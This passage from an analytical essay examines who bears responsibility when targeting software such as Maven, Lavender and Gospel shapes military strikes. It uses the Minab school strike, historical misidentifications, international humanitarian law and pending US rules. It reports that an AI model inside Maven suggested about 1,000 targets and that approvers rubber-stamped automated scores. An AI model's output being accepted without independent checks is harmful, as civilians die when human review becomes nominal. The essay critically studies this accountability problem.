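The best-known defence of the software appeared within three weeks of the strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the thousands of analysts who build target lists in advance. They said the base would have been a deliberate target, probably from a list that the United States had compiled over decades. By this account, AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets and had little to do with a building already on file.

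If the site was on the list long before Maven existed, the force might have attacked it without any software, so a different output from Maven might not have changed the outcome. That strongly supports Palantir's position, but a site on a list of possible targets is not necessarily chosen for the first morning. According to the Free Press Journal, staff processed the site through Maven with many others, and it became one of the recommended first-day targets. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. "Suggested" could mean that the software found new targets or that it sorted entries analysts had made years before. The second is much more likely for Minab, and in that case the software may have affected the site's priority but not its label.

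Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more material than analysts can, and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. This is plausible for software connected to business listings and recent images, but CENTCOM was not using the system that way, so Albergotti is comparing what the analysts actually did with what AI could have done.

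The later evidence also makes it unnecessary to choose, as his headline does, between blaming people and blaming AI, since relying too much on a machine is a human error. Bloomberg's sources list over-reliance on AI as one cause alongside flawed intelligence and dated imagery, and all three could have contributed. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, seems to hold both views. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and he warned Albergotti about the risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

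On the present evidence, people with formal authority, not a program, decided to attack the building. They meant to hit an IRGC facility, which had moved out years earlier, and did not know the building was a school. The most important choice was probably to accept old records. Confidence in Maven may have made that choice easier, but no public source shows that the commanders who set aside the alerts were the same people who trusted the software to find contradictions.

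### Who was left to look for a school?

No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site before the attack. The rules didn't require a review, but officials told Bloomberg it would have been another chance to recognise the school. CENTCOM's team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the programme, though Straight Arrow News reports that the command later refilled a few posts. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts also stopped the office's work on updating no-strike lists. Staff already knew the list was out of date when he worked there. An approver could therefore infer very little from the absence of a no-strike marker over a building.

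In 2022 the Pentagon adopted an action plan for the programme, with 11 objectives and 133 actions, all due by the end of September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026) reported on 13 May that the department had mostly completed seven objectives by February 2025 and partly completed the other four. That month two senior officials proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the programme. Hegseth had not announced a decision more than a year later, but parts of the department stopped work anyway, and none of the objectives was complete by the deadline.

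Some of the abandoned work is directly relevant to cases like Minab. The plan provided for red teams, outside groups that challenge planners' work, partly to avoid misidentifying targets. The Army stopped funding the red teams' instructors and a nearly finished database of civilian harm. The inspector general wrote that commands needed training on cognitive bias and common standards for positive identification. Officials from the Joint Staff and the regional commands warned that losing the staff and money would raise the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes.

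The inspector general evaluated the programme and did not investigate the strike, so the report can't establish that a larger team would have saved the school. The Joint Staff disputed several of the report's conclusions, while The Intercept (2026) reports that a former chief of harm assessments called it a "whitewash". Just Security describes concerns about the office's political independence after the administration dismissed the previous inspector general. The inspector general's report also describes problems that predate the cuts, including slow hiring and a steering committee that did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024.

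At half an hour per target, checking the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken even ten specialists 50 hours each, so they would have had to choose which sites to check. A building on the edge of a base, with an old record and its own gate to the street, should have been a high priority, but somebody would first have had to look at a recent image to see the gate.

The Pentagon's investigation could settle much of this, because investigators examined computer logs as well as imagery and targeting records. The logs might show who opened the file for this site and for how long. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted findings in April, and CENTCOM has held them since. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official said the outside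 investigation was meant to replace that review. That makes some sense, because the outdated data reportedly came from the DIA, which would have been checking its own work. But Cohen's sources also said CENTCOM had restricted access to the interviews with those involved, which could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes.

In mid-October, advisers to Hegseth intended to hold the report on the school strike until after the 3 November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said that the investigation was continuing. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and explained what had happened within a month. The Hindustan Times reports that a UN-backed mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike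 was a war crime. The White House rejects that finding.

### Lavender and Gospel

In Gaza, the main dispute is how closely people reviewed the software's output. Israel's Lavender system scores individuals by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and its Gospel system proposes buildings as targets. The most detailed public account of Lavender is Yuval Abraham's article *Lavender* (2024) in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, for which he interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers.

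The officers told him that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90 per cent of the identifications were right. The army then gave general permission to use the lists, without requiring officers to examine the underlying intelligence or find out why the system had picked a person. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. The system's known errors included marking police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name.

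The check of the target's sex was a real one, and it was partly independent of the score because officers could listen to a voice on an intercepted call. But it could catch only one kind of mistake, the nomination of a woman. A man with the same name as a fighter would always pass. If 10 of every 100 nominations were wrong and one of those ten was a woman, the check would leave 99 nominations, nine of them wrong, and the error rate would fall from 10 per cent to about 9.

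If the officers' account is accurate, the approver with 20 seconds decided very little, but the software didn't necessarily decide the rest. Somebody senior looked at a sample, learned that about one identification in ten was wrong, and accepted that rate for thousands of people. The officers also told Abraham that the number of people on the list depended on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a militant. People made these choices with better information about the system's precision than most commanders have, but without considering any particular target. The officers who reviewed individual targets had neither the time nor the instructions to question the choice.

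The Israeli military denies most of this. In a reply published by The Guardian, it called the system "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said the database is not a list of people forces may attack, that the military uses no AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

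The disagreement is partly about words. A database that cross-references sources can also give every person in it a score, and whether that makes it a list of targets depends on how staff use it. Directives are weak evidence about practice, since an officer can spend 20 seconds on a target even when the rules demand independent examination. But the six officers are anonymous, chose to speak to a magazine critical of the war, and may not be typical. In an experiment by Shereshevsky and his colleagues, Israeli personnel were less willing to approve strikes proposed by a system than by human officers, which also counts against the idea of eager rubber-stamping. But nobody in that experiment had been ordered to treat the system's list as good enough. The army could resolve the question by publishing how long approvers spent on each nomination and how many they refused.

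A few official statements describe Gospel's output. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the system had produced 100 new targets a day during the fighting of 2021, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before. He said that forces attacked half of them. Reviewers may have rejected the other half, which would be substantial human control, or the air force may have attacked the most important targets first and run out of time.

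In a later statement, the military described Gospel as producing recommendations for an analyst, with the goal of a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's identification. A match suggests the identification is right if the analyst works from separate evidence and reaches her answer before she sees the machine's. If she sees the recommendation first, the match rate will also rise whenever she stops checking, and a unit that measures success by the match rate will reward her for not checking.

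### A vehicle in Barisha

The 2019 attack in Barisha, which killed two friends of the farm labourer Barakat, shows how software can influence a strike by directing people's attention. According to Shabibi, Maven detected their vehicle while most US surveillance was focused on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound, about 300 metres away.

The software's output seems to have made a difference, because without that detection perhaps nobody would have noticed the vehicle in time to attack it. But as far as the public account goes, Maven detected only that a vehicle was there. The ground commander who called in the attack had to judge whether it was a threat, at night and in the middle of a raid, with his own troops close by. From above, three labourers on their way home from an olive press could easily look the same as three fighters coming to help Baghdadi. The commander made the decision, but he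 had very little information that could have justified not attacking.

A vehicle that suddenly appears on a commander's screen during a raid probably seems more significant than one that a drone has followed since the olive press. The software's detection included no history of the vehicle. It is unknown whether anyone looked for more information before the helicopters fired. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book, so neither Barakat nor the journalists who took up his case could have asked about it earlier.

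### Civilian harm in Somalia

One strike can't show whether Maven makes civilian deaths more or less likely. Shabibi tried to answer that question by studying Somalia, where US special forces received the software in December 2017. Its models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country, so it should have been well suited to conditions there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts.

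The Intercept published the same investigation under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). The headline describes a correlation, but Shabibi claims only that there is no evidence of a benefit. That lack of evidence is a fair answer to people who promise that AI will save civilians, but it does not show that Maven killed more of them.

In March 2017 President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia, and the number of attacks rose. Either change could have increased civilian deaths even without Maven. Records of which strikes used Maven's algorithms remain classified, so a comparison of the periods before and after December 2017 mixes strikes that used them with strikes that did not, including those where operators had disconnected the software. A better test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under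 the same rules, but only the US military has the records to do it.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis air defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 despite having accurate data in front of them. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on the plane.

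Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation. The recordings from Aegis showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. The crew told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards the ship and transmitting a code they associated with an Iranian F-14 fighter. Aegis had recorded measurements that pointed to a civilian aircraft, and the crew misidentified it. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, which is not strictly accurate.

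The code error resembles the mistaken association of the radio with the water tanker. Military aircraft also used the airport at Bandar Abbas, and Fogarty thought an operator might have left his equipment pointed at the runway after the airliner took off, picked up the signal of a military aircraft on the ground, and assigned it to the airliner. The altitude error is harder to explain. Fogarty attributed it to stress and to the crew fitting what they saw to the attack they expected.

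Rogers had the authority and used it, so by any ordinary standard he made the decision. He could have known enough to refuse, because consoles in the same room showed the correct altitude. But he relied on what his officers called out, and the large displays in front of him did not show altitude. Fogarty recommended changing them so that they could. The case is weaker support than it first seems for the view that people should have trusted the machine, because Rogers never rejected a correct report from Aegis. His crew had garbled the report before it reached him.

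### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system itself had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were broad because engineers had based them on weapons from around the world rather than on Iraq's. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had probably failed too, so the battery did not receive the one signal that could have shown that the classification was wrong.

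The engagement required the crew's approval, and they gave it. They believed a missile was coming at them, had no working data link to their headquarters, and had training that focused on reacting quickly to threats, not on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the system to reclassify it. Waiting was the only independent check they had, and it could have killed them if the missile had been real.

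On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had reported an incoming ballistic missile where there was only an aircraft. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare for a possible engagement. The battery fired because its computer was still in automatic mode, although apparently nobody had meant the order as an authorisation.

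## Whom does the law treat as deciding?

The officer who ordered his Patriot launchers to "ready" did not mean to authorise an attack, but his order led to one. Lawyers examining such a strike don't have to identify a single person whose act triggered it. The main treaty rule, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and tactics that keep harm to civilians low, and refrain from attacking if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

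### Planners as well as approvers

The word "plan" extends these duties to people who never approve anything. An analyst who assembles the folder on building 212 is planning an attack in the ordinary sense of the word, and so is the specialist who matches a bomb to the building. Both remain responsible after a commander signs, and the commander is responsible too, even though they have already checked.

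Governments disagreed about how far down the ranks the main duties should apply. Switzerland joined the Protocol on the condition that they bound only officers commanding a battalion or larger, and dropped the condition in 2005. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, most delegations wanted one rule that would also cover junior officers in close combat. The commentary also says that commanders far from the target, who have to rely on what others tell them, remain responsible and must ask for more information if they have even slight doubt.

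The rule probably doesn't cover the people who build the software. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, so planning one means preparing a particular use of force. An engineer who set the threshold for a yellow box a year earlier hasn't done that, but an intelligence chief who tells her staff to fill tomorrow's target list with every box above the threshold probably has. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. This looser duty could cover more of the work on data and models, but it would be hard to apply to a contractor in an office at home.

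This is closest to the view that many people decide a strike together. It also answers the worry that nobody is responsible for a shared decision, because each planner has a duty she can breach on her own.

### What is feasible when software makes the picture?

Many states define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances of the time, including military ones. The standard therefore rises with a force's means. A brigade with a spare drone, for example, may have to send it for a second look.

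Software that speeds up targeting should make more checks feasible. If staff used to need four hours to prepare a target and now need 20 minutes, they can spend another half an hour checking it against separate evidence and still work almost five times as fast as before. A force in that position can hardly claim that it had no time to check, unless the target is urgent, such as a launcher that may fire in ten minutes. Urgency is then one of the military circumstances that help determine what is feasible.

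It is less clear whether a force can cite a staff shortage that it created. One specialist in civilian harm could not have checked the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran, but CENTCOM had ten before the cuts. Under a strict reading of "circumstances of the time", only the one who remained would count.

In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia reported on NATO's bombing campaign. It wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets, and must direct forces to use the available technical means to identify them. It left commanders some discretion over which resources to use. On this view, a commander may check some targets less thoroughly than others, but she must have a working way to check them.

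No international court has ruled on whether accepting a machine's nomination can count as verification. The better view is that it can't when the approver only looks again at the fused picture, because that is a "circular process" like the database review before the Belgrade strike. The answer could be different if the force had tested the software on similar targets and found that it was very rarely wrong.

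### Doubt that disappears from the screen

If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires attackers to treat that person as one. Under a separate rule, if there is doubt about whether a home, school or other object that normally serves civilians is being used for military action, attackers must presume that it is not.

Neither rule includes a number. If any doubt ruled out an attack, no software could meet the standard, since even a precision of 99 per cent leaves one nomination in a hundred wrong. Armed forces use looser tests. US troops in Iraq in 2003, for instance, had orders to reach "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. A precision of 48 per cent, as in the invented district with 376 nominations, could not meet that test without further evidence, but lawyers could argue about whether 90 per cent would.

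The person approving a strike may not know there is any doubt about the target. Suppose fusion software gives building 212 a 60 per cent chance of being a command post and a 40 per cent chance of being a clinic, but the map shows only "command post". The person whom the law expects to act on doubt never sees the 40 per cent figure. If the rule depends on what she actually doubted, a force could escape it by buying a display that hides uncertainty. It would therefore be sensible to read the rule as depending on what she would have doubted if she had seen a fair summary of the evidence.

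In July 2023, the Pentagon revised its *Law of War Manual* to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This improves on the earlier edition, which denied that the law required any such presumption. But the presumption protects civilians only if somebody also checks whether that information is still accurate. An old database entry counts as information, and the one for the school at Minab indicated a military facility.

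### States outside the Protocol

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. India, Pakistan and Turkey have not joined either. For these states, the rules come from customary international law, the practices that states follow because they regard them as legally binding.

In its 2005 study of customary law, the Red Cross concluded that each party to a conflict must do everything feasible to verify its targets. The United States criticised the study's methods but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Unlike Article 57, the study's rule places the duty on the party as a whole, so under customary law it may matter less which of thirty people planned or decided on an attack.

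In June 1998 Eritrean aircraft dropped cluster bombs on a neighbourhood of the Ethiopian city of Mekele, hitting a school and killing dozens of civilians, including schoolchildren. Eritrea had not joined the Protocol, but the claims commission that the two countries set up after their war held in 2004 that Article 57 best expressed the governing standard. The commission was not convinced that Eritrea had deliberately targeted the neighbourhood, but it held the country liable for failing to take all feasible precautions.

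### The Rendulic rule

Individuals have a stronger defence than states do. In late 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic was retreating through northern Norway and expected Soviet troops to pursue him. His army removed the population and burned down their houses so that the enemy could not use them. The Soviet troops did not follow. In 1948 a US military tribunal at Nuremberg found that the destruction had not been militarily necessary, but acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have judged it necessary from the conditions as they appeared to him. The tribunal convicted him of other crimes.

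Lawyers now use the Rendulic rule to mean that courts should judge commanders on the information available to them at the time. The rule is fair because nobody could command if they had to answer for facts that nobody could have told them. But "available" can mean the information a commander had or the information they could have obtained. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it referred to information from all sources that is "reasonably available". In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have concluded from reasonable use of the available information.

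Incomplete information can therefore excuse the person who approved a strike or count against her, depending on why it was incomplete. Suppose a force has bombed the clinic in building 212.

| Where the fact about the clinic was | Does the picture excuse the approver? | Who else may have failed to verify? |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere the force could reasonably have looked | Yes | Nobody |
| In another unit's files | Probably | The staff who built the target, and the force as a whole |
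| In a note three clicks away | Only if she had no time to open it | The commander who set the pace |
| Not in the system, but the screen showed that the record was ten years old | Probably not | Anyone who told her to ignore the date |

A German case from Afghanistan shows how generous this standard can be. In September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein ordered US jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked near Kunduz. The aircraft's infrared video showed people only as dots. An informant, through an intermediary, maintained that they were all insurgents. The pilots offered to fly low over the crowd to scatter it, but Klein refused. The bombs killed dozens of civilians, many of whom had come to collect fuel. Federal prosecutors closed the case against Klein in 2010 because he had believed that only insurgents were there. In 2016 Germany's highest civil court rejected the families'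 claims for compensation.

Klein had no targeting software, but his position resembled that of an approver with a label and a blurred image. He asked his one source repeatedly, which made him more confident but gave him no independent evidence. If that is enough in law, an approver who relies on a fused picture with three matching entries will nearly always have an excuse, even if all three come from the same report.

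### What the state knows and what a person intends

The Rendulic rule is much less use to a government. A state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do in a war, even if its software misled them. It also has more information than any one of its officers. The analyst who recorded the change at Minab in 2019 worked for the same government as the commanders who attacked the site, so her note was certainly available to the United States, even if perhaps not to them.

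Convicting a person of a war crime is harder, because the prosecution must prove a state of mind. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor Iran has joined, refers to "intentionally" directing attacks against civilians. An approver who honestly believes a water tanker is a launcher does not intend to attack civilians. The Protocol uses the word "wilfully", which, according to the Red Cross commentary, includes recklessness, meaning knowingly accepting a serious risk. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough for a conviction under either text.

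Recklessness is harder to judge when software has a measured error rate. Suppose a commander approves a list of 1,000 nominations, knowing that in tests 90 per cent of nominations were correct. She should expect about 100 to be wrong, and she can be practically certain that some of the strikes will hit civilians or civilian objects. Yet she can say of each target, taken alone, that it was probably lawful, and an officer who approves only one of them accepts a one-in-ten risk of error.

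A near certainty of making some error can't be a crime by itself, or every large campaign would be criminal. Even if each target had a 99.9 per cent chance of being lawful, a force attacking 1,000 of them would have a 63 per cent chance of making at least one mistake. A court would have to ask whether a reasonable commander could accept the error rate, and whether she had passed over easy ways to reduce it. Measuring precision therefore carries a legal risk for the commander who orders it, because one who never asks for the figure may find it easier to argue that she knew of no serious risk.

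The doctrine of command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if the superiors knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. If the analyst, the lawyer and the approver all made honest mistakes, none of them committed a crime for which the doctrine could make their superior liable.

### The UN finding on Minab

On 17 September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike on the school at Minab, and that the strike was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime (Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The mission's experts called the school a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no evidence that anyone had used it for military purposes.

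The mission also concluded that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target went beyond "mere negligence", because the United States had attacked while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". This wording describes recklessness, and press reports that senior commanders set aside alerts about old intelligence would support the finding if they are accurate. Anyone who read such an alert and went ahead knew there was a risk, but an alert covering hundreds of entries may not have suggested a substantial risk at this one.

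According to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, but unnamed officials told the press about an outdated entry for a military facility. Both accounts can be true, but a report of a person's location goes out of date within hours, so it needs a more recent check than a record of a building does.

"Reasonable grounds to believe" is also a much lower standard than proof at a criminal trial, and the mission attributed awareness of the risk to "the US". A state can be responsible for a breach even if nobody identifies the officer at fault, but a prosecutor would have to name a person and prove that they knew about the risk.

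US diplomats in Geneva did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the finding, and the Pentagon has not published even preliminary results of its own investigation. The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). In June President Trump said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. That may well be true, but the mission accused the United States of recklessness, which doesn't require that purpose. The mission also found that a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd was a war crime, but CENTCOM had said in March that US forces launched no strikes into that city that day.

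### A gap, or somebody to blame?

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine contributes to a death and nobody seems to deserve the blame. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), where he argued that the makers of learning machines can't fully predict what the machines will do, and so can't fairly be held responsible for all of it. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine could justly be blamed for an autonomous weapon's atrocity, and that using such weapons is therefore wrong.

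Decision support can leave a responsibility gap even when people are involved at every step and somebody always approves the strike. The person who approves it may not be to blame if she had only twenty seconds to decide and acted on an honest belief. The analyst relied on a label, the engineer planned no attack, and the commander followed an approved procedure.

Critics deny that such cases leave nobody answerable. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that people can demand explanations and changes from those involved even when nobody had full control. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, compares weapons to bridges, for which society decides how much risk of collapse to tolerate. If a bridge within that limit collapses, the deaths may be nobody's fault, but if the bridge was riskier than that, the people who allowed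 traffic onto it are to blame.

The bridge comparison suits targeting software well, since it moves the main responsibility from the approver to whoever put the system into service. However, engineers inspect bridges and publish the standards, while the public doesn't know Maven's precision or what precision the Pentagon would consider too low. The people whose risk matters most live in another country and had no say in setting that threshold. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes making states pay for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons, even if no one proves fault. Extending this to decision support would compensate families without settling who decided, although a state could still deny carrying out the strike.

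The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries about the opposite outcome, in which one person takes too much of the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that an operator with little control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation. Her cases include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on the operators and pilots.

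Armed forces have rarely punished approvers severely when strikes went wrong, even though approvers seem ideally placed to take the blame. Officials say that a human makes every decision, which implies that a human made the mistake. After the Belgrade strike, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. The committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought it wrong to hold the aircrew responsible, because others had given them the wrong target, and inappropriate to pursue senior leaders, because another agency had misinformed them. The Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul drone strike of August 2021. So far, strikes on wrong targets have more often ended with nobody held responsible than with a scapegoat, though that could change if a government needed to defend an expensive system.

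### Directive 3000.09

Rules on weapons could in principle fill some of these gaps before a strike. The main American policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase lacks a clear definition. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

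Whether the directive covers software like Maven depends on what counts as part of a weapon system. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes functions that identify possible targets, point them out to operators and rank them, provided that an operator selects the targets to engage. This sounds much like Maven, but a map in a headquarters isn't obviously part of a weapon system. A version that sends coordinates directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer is more plausibly part of one. Even if the directive covers that version, a semi-autonomous system doesn't need the senior review.

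People who follow the directive closely treat planning software as outside it. The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend the directive to such software, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said that planners in the Iran war had used AI to help choose targets and weapons, and that the proposal would bring this under some form of governance. Section 1061 of the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives the directive, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. A system outside the directive needs no waiver, so the Pentagon would not have to tell Congress about it under that section.

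*National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update is supposed to respect the chain of command and keep pace with the capabilities of AI. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version was public by late November.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that in April the Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine, which describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The document warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". If the shift happens, there may be no one who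 approves a particular strike. Under Article 57, the people who "plan or decide" would then be mainly those who chose where, when and against what the system could act.

### The defence bills for 2027

Congress is considering two versions of tighter rules in the annual defence authorisation bill. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a section on AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". The section expressly covers target development and recommendations to engage. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Pentagon would have to set requirements for approving, testing and auditing such systems, for training their users, and for letting operators intervene.

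"Materially influence" is a useful test because it doesn't depend on whether a person approves the result. Software that ranks 300 buildings materially influences which ones a force attacks, even if an officer approves each strike. But the section leaves nearly all the content to the Pentagon and doesn't require it to suspend anything in the meantime. The section before it sets a goal of making AI systems available on the department's main platforms within 30 days of their public release, which would leave little time to test them on combat data.

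The Senate committee's version is more specific. As Liang describes it, systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, let people intervene, and give them adequate information for monitoring. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses. These records could help an investigator determine whether an approver had any reason to refuse. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the systems work in realistic conditions, although the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. In a separate bill, Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) lists intelligence support to lethal targeting and decision support in time-sensitive operations among "high-consequence" uses of AI.

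None of this was law by late November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, with control of both chambers about to change hands.

### Reviewing software as a weapon

States that have joined Additional Protocol I must also review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to establish whether its use would be illegal. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. A force that selects its targets with a program has arguably adopted a new method of warfare, even if the program only produces a list and doesn't look like a weapon. Klaudia Klonowska, who proposed the distinction between systems that make decisions and those that support them, has argued that these reviews should cover decision support.

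A review would require someone to examine error rates and displays before the first strike. It would also have to keep up with changes to the software. A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons calls for legal reviews to take about 10 days, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. That is fast for a legal review, but the team supporting Ukraine retrained Maven's algorithms overnight. Reviewers would need to set limits in advance on how much a model could change before they had to review it again.

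### The talks in Geneva

Governments have long discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that governments instead gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference chose "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

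Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks work by consensus, so any of the existing treaty's 128 parties can block an agreement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a binding agreement and wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restricts the rest.

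Even a strong treaty of this kind might leave Maven untouched, because the talks concern weapons that attack without anyone having to approve the strike, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The narrow scope is practical because a treaty covering every program that informs an attack would extend to weather forecasts and spreadsheets, and the talks are already slow. But states could respond to a ban by adding an approval button and changing nothing else. To prevent this, the expert group would have to define what a person must know and be able to do for their approval to count as intervention.

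### When a score is a decision

European courts have faced a similar problem with loans. A German bank refused a woman credit after SCHUFA, a company that scores people's creditworthiness, gave it a negative assessment of her. When she asked SCHUFA to disclose what it held about her, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it made no decision, because it only supplied information and the bank chose whether to lend. Palantir's executives say something similar about Maven.

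The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in December 2023. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan almost every time an applicant had a poor score.

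The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as deciding, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but wouldn't have had to explain it to her. An investigator who asks an approver why the software ranked building 212 so highly has the same difficulty.

The bank's refusal of the loan was also a decision, and the judgment doesn't imply otherwise. By the same reasoning, a ranked list of targets could count as a decision without removing any responsibility from the officer who approved the strikes. A court would need to know how strongly she drew on the list, and how often she departed from it would be relevant evidence.

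No court could apply this law to a strike, because the regulation doesn't cover activities outside EU law, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The EU's separate AI Act expressly excludes systems used only for military purposes. Neither law binds American or Israeli forces. The remedies would also be hard to transfer. A loan applicant can contest the result and ask for a person to review it, but someone on a target list doesn't know he is on it, and a force that notified the people on its list would also warn the real fighters.

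## How can one test whether an authorisation does any work?

A court that wanted to know how strongly an approver relied on the software's list would probably start by counting how often she refused its recommendations. The share of recommendations that approvers reject or change is called the override rate, and a force can calculate it from its own logs. The rate means little by itself, even though a very low one looks like proof of rubber-stamping.

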